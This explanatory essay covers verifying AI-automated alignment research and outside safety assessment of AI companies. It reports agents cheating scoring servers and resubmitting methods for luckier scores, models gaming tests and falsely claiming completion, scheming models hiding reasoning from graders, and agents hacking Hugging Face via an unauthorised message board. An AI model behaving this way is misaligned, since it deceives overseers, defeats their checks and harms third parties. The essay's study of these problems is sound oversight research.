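The April study by Wen and colleagues with nine copies of Claude was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. The less capable model stands in for people who may someday have to supervise systems smarter than they are. The teacher was a small model that anyone can download, and the student was another about eight times its size. The models' main task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better.

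The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

where the best score is what the student achieves after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

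People then tested whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere. The best one, developed on chatbot replies, recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's own training system, they found no improvement they could distinguish from chance.

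The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. On code, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. But some of the tricks also worked on harder problems of the same type, so an outsider who only reran the official tests would have confirmed the inflated scores.

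Outsiders can repeat most of the study because the code, data and both models are public. A single training run takes less than two hours, so testing one of the agents' methods takes far less time than repeating the whole search. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on Claude Sonnet 4, which produced the least favourable result for the agents.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). For each failure, five agents wrote programs to retrain a small public model, and each program could run for about 30 minutes on one chip.

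The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. On each one, the researchers measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on just one benchmark. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

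For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could only submit a written proposal, without testing or revising it, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. A summary by Anthropic gives 85% for the agents and 20% for the human researchers on deception. These figures seem to compare the average of the agents' best methods with the average human proposal, which makes the gap look larger than it would if both sides' best methods were compared.

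People did little of the detailed checking. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses. AI monitors then checked each program for forbidden shortcuts and compared it with the short paper that described it. After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' working records and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor that looked for shortcuts was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have overlooked the same problems they did.

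The code and benchmarks from this study are public too, but outsiders cannot repeat its last experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. This retraining closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

### Tasks without a clear test

Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that has no such score. They call a task hard to supervise if it has no clear test of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture doesn't qualify, because people are very good at it even though it is hard to define exactly what makes a picture show a bus. People are much worse at judging what an experiment implies about how an AI system will behave after release. Developers can't safely release a dangerous system to find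 out, so they test it in other ways, such as with questions about honesty, and then have to decide how much the results mean.

Someone has to combine all this evidence into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the system is to be unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the risk that the system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The assessment can be wrong because one of the results behind it is wrong or, even if every result is right, because the people combining them treat them as more independent than they are.

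Here is an example with invented numbers. You start out thinking that a new system is as likely to be scheming as not, then read ten papers, each with a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and you still think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers tell you nothing. The probability of scheming is then

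0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about fifty times higher, even if every paper reported its own experiment correctly.

Scientists have often misjudged evidence, and later work has usually corrected them. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake in its safety assessment.

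### Would more reviewers find the errors?

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be harder to spot in AI-produced research: the mistakes may be unfamiliar, training may have removed the obvious ones, the agents may share assumptions, there may be too much research to read, and people may be unable to understand some of the arguments.

Open scrutiny should help most with unfamiliar mistakes. In one example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model taking the test can see the name. A reviewer looking for the usual human errors might not think about file names, but a larger and more varied group is more likely to include someone who does. Adding readers would not catch a subtler version of this mistake. Language models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice,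 so a model might recognise a test that looks natural to every human reader. Someone would have to run an experiment, or perhaps ask another model, to discover this.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find, even as it reduces their number. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an untrained agent makes ten errors that reviewers have a 70% chance of noticing and ten that they have a 10% chance of noticing. The reviewers find eight of the 20, or 40%. If training stops the agent from making those eight errors, three of the easier ones and nine of the harder ones remain, and the same reviewers can expect to find only three of the 12, or 25%.

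A company's experts are especially likely to miss these errors if the model learned from their ratings, or from those of people like them. Outsiders with different backgrounds could find some of the errors, as the computer scientist did with the MIT materials paper, but their advantage would shrink if the company trained later models on the outsiders' comments. Outsiders would be no better at catching errors caused by a bias that everyone shares, and adding more reviewers who share it might just make people more confident in the wrong answer.

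More readers would help check the large amount of research, if enough qualified people volunteered. But some of the worst errors may be visible only across many papers. Agents that are copies of one model may all make the same unstated assumption, and a hundred volunteers who each read one paper might each find it reasonable. A small team that reads the whole collection, including unpublished work, is better placed to notice the pattern. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense the collection into a few new papers that people could check. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these papers alone, to test whether they omit anything important.

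Neither expert review nor open scrutiny would work on an argument that no human can follow. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. String theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman work in their own field. A proof assistant could check such an argument if it were a formal proof, but most claims about safety don't rest on formal proofs.

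These five reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how much harder the errors are to find. They do cite evidence that models misreport their work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying their agents' ideas than it would have taken to come up with them. But those ideas came with a score, so this is little evidence about research without one.

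Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would give better evidence. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The experiment resembles the *BMJ*'s trial with planted errors, except that it could also include errors in how the papers fit together.

### Which readers each kind of work needs

Whether a task is hard to supervise also depends on who is supervising. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some tasks are easy for an expert to judge and hard for everyone else. For the three kinds of alignment work that Cotton-Barratt distinguishes, this is roughly what different readers could be expected to find:

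| Kind of work | General programmers | Machine-learning researchers | Alignment specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical: experiments | Bugs, wrong data, results that do not rerun | Faulty training, leaked test questions, unfair comparisons | Tests that measure the wrong thing |
| Conceptual: what to aim for and how to measure it | Very little | Unrealistic assumptions about how models learn | Most of the errors that anyone finds, though they often disagree |
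| Direct: making a particular system more aligned | Bugs in any code the company releases | Side effects that appear when they use the system | Flaws in the training, if the company gives them access |

Empirical work is the best candidate for open scrutiny. Carlsmith expects people to judge it about as well as they judge physics or biology, because a reader who doubts an explanation can suggest another experiment. Experiments on AI models are also fast and often cheap. But Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though the people who run the experiments usually do it. Many programmers could therefore confirm every number in a paper without noticing that its benchmark measures the wrong thing.

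No experiment can settle conceptual questions in time, so reviewers have to reason and argue about them. Carlsmith compares this work to philosophy and to predicting the distant future, where intelligent people have long disagreed without resolving much. Mathematics helps with only part of the problem. The alignment researcher David Africa argues that AI can suggest ways to formalise an idea but can't yet replace human judgement about whether the formal version captures the right concern. Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they check that a theorem written in Lean matches what they mean, but alignment researchers often don't agree on what they mean.

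Cotton-Barratt describes direct work as engineering rather than science. It includes auditing one system's training data and monitoring that system while it learns. Outsiders can test the finished system, but they seldom see the data or the training, and good test results might also mislead them. Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers could become better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment, in which case choosing the system that scores best could make things worse.

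Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Most people judge a physics textbook partly by its arguments and partly by who wrote it and how the publisher checked it. A murder suspect's long, consistent alibi is good evidence partly because most people couldn't invent one so detailed. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a convincing paper is weaker evidence if its author is very good at writing convincing papers whether or not they are true.

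Outsiders can mostly check only the work itself, and some faults can't be seen there. An agent in the August study resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and nobody could have found the problem by reading the code. The monitor found it in the records of what the agent had done. An outsider would need those records too, or would have to rerun the method several times and notice that the published score was unusually high.

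### Checking a claim about deception

In the August study, the agents' best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks. The method was for Gemma-2-2B, a small public model from Google. In the agent's own example, the model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia when simply asked, but changes its answer if the user offers a $200 tip for the one they want to hear. It may also repeat a false statement from a document it has to continue.

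The agent's method is to collect the model's answers to plain questions and train the model to give the same answers under pressure. This could teach the model to contradict everything users tell it, so the training data includes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true or false.

General programmers could check much of the code, such as whether those pairs differ only in that way. But they could miss bugs specific to machine learning. The best human proposal for the same problem warns that some faster software for training Gemma leaves out a step the model needs, which corrupts the training. A programmer who had never trained such a model might see switching to that software as a sensible way to save time.

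Anyone could check part of the data. The false statements come from lists of 50 simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, which a reader could look up in an hour or so. Checking the model's answers to the 280 open-ended questions would take longer but matters more, because if the model is wrong when nobody is putting pressure on it, the method teaches it to be wrong consistently. A machine-learning researcher who knows the benchmarks should also check whether the training examples imitate them. In the August study, the monitor detected such imitation in ten methods.

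Volunteers could also check the benchmarks' answers more thoroughly than the researchers did. If 5% of a benchmark's answers were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong ones 28% of the time. The benchmarks in the study averaged about 200 questions, few enough for one person to check them all.

Checking the statistics takes statistical training but not much knowledge of AI. The 82% is the best of about 150 results, so it is probably partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and used a separate benchmark and an audit to test whether the improvement was real.

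A statistician might also question the study's claim that the methods preserve the model's general abilities. The deception method lowered the model's score for following instructions by about 10 points but still passed, because the study rejected a method only when the drop was too large to attribute to chance. With only 200 prompts in the test, that meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. An appendix explains that passing rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged. The abstract omits this caveat.

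Judging the choice of benchmarks takes a specialist in deception. These benchmarks test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Lying because of an instruction is a different problem, which the researchers deliberately excluded from the unseen benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the method reduces that kind of lying.

The study's jailbreak work shows how much the choice can matter. Three teams of agents each worked on a single benchmark and improved their scores on it, but on average their methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the teams had not seen. Some high-scoring methods had mostly taught the model to refuse, and in the worst case it answered only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check rejected those methods, but someone first had to realise it was needed.

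The winning method reduced deception less in the audit than on the benchmarks. In the audit, another AI model invents conversations that might tempt the trained model to lie, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The untrained model scored 7.5 and the winning method 5.7, which closes about 28% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4, so most of the agents' effort to reach the top seems to have brought no further improvement in the audit. Any careful reader could notice the gap between the audit and benchmark results, but the two scales measure different things, and specialists are needed to judge which is more informative about deception.

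The hardest step is inferring how safe a system that many people will use would be. The method also worked on a Gemma model that was 4.5 times as large, but that model is still small. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. Chen and colleagues also cite a warning by Africa and Arathi Mani (2026) that consistency training, the general approach behind this method, can entrench a model's existing misaligned tendencies. The method trains a model to repeat under pressure what it says in ordinary conversation, so it makes the model more honest only if the model was already honest in ordinary conversation.

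Machine-learning researchers could test some of these concerns on public models. Alignment specialists would have to study a company's most advanced system, and how the company trained it, to find out whether the method makes that system safer. They might still disagree, because they would be predicting from tests how the system will behave when it has a real opportunity to deceive someone.

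## How much safety research can be published, and what limited access offers

Alignment specialists can study a company's most advanced system only if the company lets them. The company could publish what they need or show it to a few of them under agreed conditions. How much it can share depends on what it has reason to withhold, and those reasons apply much more to some parts of a project than to others.

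### Reasons for withholding research

Some safety research could help people do harm. To find out how dangerous a model might become, researchers sometimes make it as dangerous as they can. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Anyone can download this model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and use them to run or retrain it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company retrained gpt-oss to see whether an attacker could make it highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. Complete instructions for doing so would help that attacker, much as the cryptographic attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding would.

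The danger in publishing safety research often lies in a few details, which a company can show only to selected outsiders. OpenAI shared its methods and results for gpt-oss with outside assessors over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Much alignment research is also harmless to publish. Someone could reverse the August study's method for making Gemma-2-2B more honest to make the model lie, but they could easily train a small model to lie without it.

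Trade secrets are a stronger reason for secrecy, at least from the company's point of view. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, divides them into two kinds in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Diffuse secrets are valuable only in bulk. A rival could train its own model on millions of pages of a better model's reasoning, but would gain little from fifty pages. Concentrated secrets, such as a new training algorithm, may fit into a sentence or two. A company can protect diffuse secrets by limiting how much data visitors can take from its computers, but visitors can remember a concentrated secret, so the company has to rely on non-disclosure agreements to protect it.

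Apollo replies that other industries already trust outsiders with sensitive information. Financial auditors see information that could move share prices, and chip factories handle the designs of competing clients. A company could also start with an old training run, whose secrets have lost most of their value, or run an assessor's search itself and hand over only the scores. These are good answers for giving a few people access, but they help less with publication. They also let the company decide what counts as a secret, and it may be tempted to define that too broadly when a result is embarrassing.

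Privacy matters when research uses records of real conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and colleagues, and deleting the names isn't always enough, since a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone. However, most experiments don't need real users. In the August study's audit, another AI model generated the conversations. To study how a model treats actual customers, an assessor could search the records on the company's own computers and take away only the counts.

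The remaining reason is that a test can lose its value once models have trained on it. Suppose that a model can really answer 60% of the questions on a test, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them from a web page. It then scores

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

and looks better than it is. Publishing a test for misbehaviour may also make it easier to recognise. As Apollo Research (2026) warned in May, a model that can tell tests from real use may behave more safely in the tests.

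Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from correcting wrong answers in it. One compromise is to publish part of the test. If its owner releases 500 of 1,000 questions and a model later scores 72% on those and 60% on the hidden ones, the gap is about four times what chance would typically produce, so the published questions have probably leaked into the model's training data. The owner has to keep the other half from the company as well as the public. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, including held-out test questions. The test requires running the evaluator's questions on the company's model, but neither side wants to hand over its part.

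### What each part of a project would reveal

These reasons rarely apply to a whole project. The table is a rough judgement of how a company could treat each part, not any company's policy.

| Material | Who could see it | Errors this would expose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Everyone, once the company has removed dangerous details | Weak arguments, contradictory figures, conclusions that go beyond the results | Low, though one sentence can reveal a trade secret |
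| Code | Everyone, if it runs on public models; assessors, if it belongs to the company's training system | Bugs, unfair comparisons, results that do not rerun | Misuse of attack code; concentrated secrets |
| Transcripts of what models and agents did | Everyone, for a small random sample without real users; assessors, for the rest | Cheating, misread behaviour, monitors that miss things | Privacy; rivals training on them in bulk |
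| Test items | Everyone, for part of the test; assessors, for the rest | Wrong answers, tests that measure the wrong thing | Later models learn the test |
| Model weights | Everyone, for small models; for the most advanced, assessors could use the model without copying it | Results that fail when repeated, side effects, behaviour the tests missed | Misuse that nobody can undo; loss of the company's main asset |
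| Record of decisions during training | Assessors, and perhaps everyone in a redacted form | Problems that the company hid by retraining and did not fix | Some concentrated secrets |

A small release would probably achieve most if it consisted of transcripts. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its runs, a random sample of 100 transcripts has an 87% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.98^100). A hundred transcripts are of little use to a rival, so the company could publish them and let anyone check its description of common behaviour. If the misbehaviour happens once in 10,000 runs, a sample of that size has only a 1% chance of including a case. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 transcripts, and publishing that many would give away something valuable. Assessors with access to the full records would therefore have to do most of the checking for rare behaviour, which may be the most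 dangerous kind.

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of alignment research that companies could open to outsiders. Any estimate would depend on how that share is measured. By number of experiments, nearly all of the August study is open, but the one experiment outsiders can't repeat comes closest to the systems people use.

The law leaves most of these choices to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish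 a summary of their training content and to give regulators more detailed technical documents on request. Neither law requires companies to publish the code, transcripts or test items behind their conclusions.

### Evidence transparency

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra calls this "evidence transparency" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

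Cotra argues that outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for evidence that would test them, whereas many people want them to verify AI companies' safety claims as an auditor verifies accounts. Cotra considers the claims too vague to verify, and says there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. For instance, a company may report good scores on alignment benchmarks without anyone being able to tell whether training just taught the model to do well on benchmarks.

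Publishing that evidence would help the companies learn from each other. Sharing details in private is socially and legally awkward for competitors, so they mostly rely on each other's public papers and reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy a safety method. Publication would also help scientists outside the industry, who currently know far too little to take much part in setting standards. Cotra expects these scientists to weigh safety against speed differently from the companies because they gain less from going fast.

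Cotra also wants outsiders to be able to judge the evaluators. If a team spends a month inside a company and announces only that the company's practices are adequate, nobody else can tell whether the team did careful work, so a company could hire whoever was friendliest. Editors have the same difficulty recognising good reviewers. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods publicly, other scientists can judge their competence better than they could from a CV, and a lenient team risks its reputation.

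Cotra had recently tried to follow this advice. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research, described the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They included an appendix on their methods but didn't release their prompts or code. Readers can therefore question how the team interpreted the evidence but can't rerun the analysis. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation should be about as good as the investigators' own.

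OpenAI also published a report on the incident. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered and showed little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. Mowshowitz found the outsiders' report far more revealing. This is one reader's opinion, and Mowshowitz had long expected incidents of this sort, but OpenAI had access to its own records, so limited access would not explain the omissions.

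Apollo argues nearly the opposite about what to publish. In a July article, it considers a company that claims no version of its model was gaming its training in pursuit of a harmful goal. The evidence is too sensitive to release, so Apollo suggests that an independent party could review it and report "only that conclusion". Cotra's objection applies here, since readers would have to trust that the reviewers are competent. But Apollo is right that some evidence can't be public, and a good team's conclusion, even without the evidence, is better than one from the company alone.

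A team could reconcile the two positions by publishing its methods, its counts and a random sample of transcripts, and withholding only the secrets. Selection is still a problem, since someone who reads 50,000 transcripts and publishes the 20 most alarming may give readers a false impression even if everything published is true. The random sample would help with that, as would announcing what the team plans to look for before it starts.

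### Paying people to read

Someone still has to check published evidence, and few people volunteer to do this for a long technical paper. The Alignment Journal, which covers research on understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. It also publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Authors can submit a preprint at any time and in any format.

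The journal combines expert review with open scrutiny. It lists papers under review with their abstracts and the number of reviewers so far, and readers can nominate themselves to review one. This lets people with unusual but relevant knowledge volunteer even if no editor would have thought to ask them. The published summary then gives readers some idea of what the reviewers checked, which the label "peer-reviewed" alone does not.

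Four papers on the journal's front page show what it might be good for. They include a mathematical study of when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions, even if no reviewer is trustworthy alone, and a survey of the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. This kind of research depends more on its reasoning than on any company's records, so a referee can see nearly everything that matters. It is also hard to supervise, so the journal needs alignment specialists as referees.

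Money should increase the supply of reviewers, but nobody has shown that it makes these reviews better. The unpaid reviewers in the *BMJ* trial gave each paper little time, so paying reviewers to spend longer might help, but a bonus for speed could make reviews worse. Two of the four papers were still waiting for their first reviewer. If a paper depends on a company's private data, the journal's referees have no more power to demand that data than referees at any other journal.

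### The case for embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access the public lacks. Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

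Companies use their models internally long before release, so a dangerous model could do harm before any outside tester sees it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn about these procedures from the model alone. The finished model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo's July article explains what an assessor could learn from the training itself. A scheming model escapes detection if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. The final version might meet both conditions when an earlier version met neither. For example, a model might write halfway through training that it should please the graders to protect its own goals, and later stop writing this but still act on it. Assessors could look for such reasoning in checkpoints,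 copies of the model saved during training. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect at that stage, and that examining checkpoints would help only if it is.

With deeper access, assessors could inspect the training data and find out what the model was rewarded for. They could also review the company's decisions. For example, staff might notice alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they do it twenty times, they have in effect selected a model whose reasoning doesn't alarm them, whether or not they have fixed whatever caused the alarming reasoning. A log of the decisions would reveal this, and Apollo thinks companies could share such a log more easily than their data.

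Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them normal. Even so, it doubts that outsiders would save a company much money by finding ordinary training faults, because staff already have good reason to look for these faults and understand them better. Outsiders are needed for problems that staff have less reason to look for.

### Earlier terms for outside testers

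Outside testers used to work under tighter rules on what they could publish. OpenAI's 2025 article includes extracts from its contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts classed the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own findings from those models, and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. But a tester who thought the rules had weakened a study might not have been free to explain why.

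METR tried a different procedure with several companies in early 2026. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering), and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, after the companies approved what it could disclose, a public report covering all of them. Readers of the public report learn more than any one company had published, but can't tell what the companies removed.

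In September 2026, OpenAI added to its own rules by setting out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies have long asked the same of people who find vulnerabilities. The delay is reasonable if it has a deadline, since otherwise the company could delay publication of an unwelcome result indefinitely.

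### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The promise followed the Hugging Face attack and a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced the first agreements, with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
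|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well), and later the company's monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
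| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A report on released models only |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its access in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access for Transluce staff, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

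Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This restriction matters because internal use before release is one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds something wrong with an internal model, the committee can press for a correction, but other scientists won't be able to judge the finding or learn from it.

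Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

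These rights improve on the 2025 contracts, under which even the terms were confidential. A reader who learns that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion can give that conclusion less weight. The rights also provide a modest version of Cotra's evidence transparency, because outsiders can judge the conditions of an investigation even when they can't see all of its results.

The access is still much narrower than an employee's, as Transluce itself acknowledges. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI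 before discussing anything of substance. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides could be right, since assessors can have deep access in some areas and none in others.

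Apollo's complaints have since become sharper. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If Apollo finds no sign of subversion in that part, the result wouldn't be reassurance about the rest.

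Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it doesn't meet the September pledge, which seems right. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027. Its terms should show whether the first assessment's narrower access was a starting point or the most OpenAI will allow.

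### Skill is not independence

Skill can help assessors find a problem, and independence can let them report it without fearing the consequences. A team may have either quality without the other, though people often treat the two as a single quality called expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes internal teams as having deep knowledge of their systems and external assessors as offering independence and fresh perspectives.

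The chance that the public learns of a flaw is the chance that a team finds it multiplied by the chance that the team then publishes it. In an example with invented numbers, a company's own team has a 60% chance of finding a flaw and a 50% chance of publishing it if found, so the public has a 30% chance of hearing about it. An outside team has a 40% chance of finding the flaw but a 90% chance of publishing it, which gives 36%. If the company restricts access enough to halve the outside team's chance of finding the flaw, the figure drops to 18%, and the team's independence no longer makes up for its limited access.

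Payment is one threat to independence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. By contrast, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still find faults that nobody else would, but its findings will be more useful for improving OpenAI's models than as an outside verdict on them.

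A company's control over future access may put more pressure on assessors than payment does, because even unpaid assessors need the company's permission to return after publishing a harsh report. Cotra's proposal reduces this pressure by giving assessors a scientific reputation to protect. A legal right of access would reduce it further, because the company could no longer choose a gentler team.

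The field is also small. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo in 2023 and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing. Such connections are no sign of wrongdoing, and few people without them would know enough to do the work. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But colleagues who trained together may share assumptions, so a second team from the same group adds less than one from elsewhere.

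### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In their open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend their conduct. They write that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say Korbak followed the existing rules while the company was still writing new ones for an unprecedented investigation. They add that the investigation was particularly sensitive and that close communication with the outside investigators was essential to building trust.

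Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by people. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case was about access to an email account, which an executive had granted for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove when asked. Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported this within minutes. The researchers also deny leaking information to the press about new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They mention a further allegation, about a board-level memo, and say that nobody had raised it with them.

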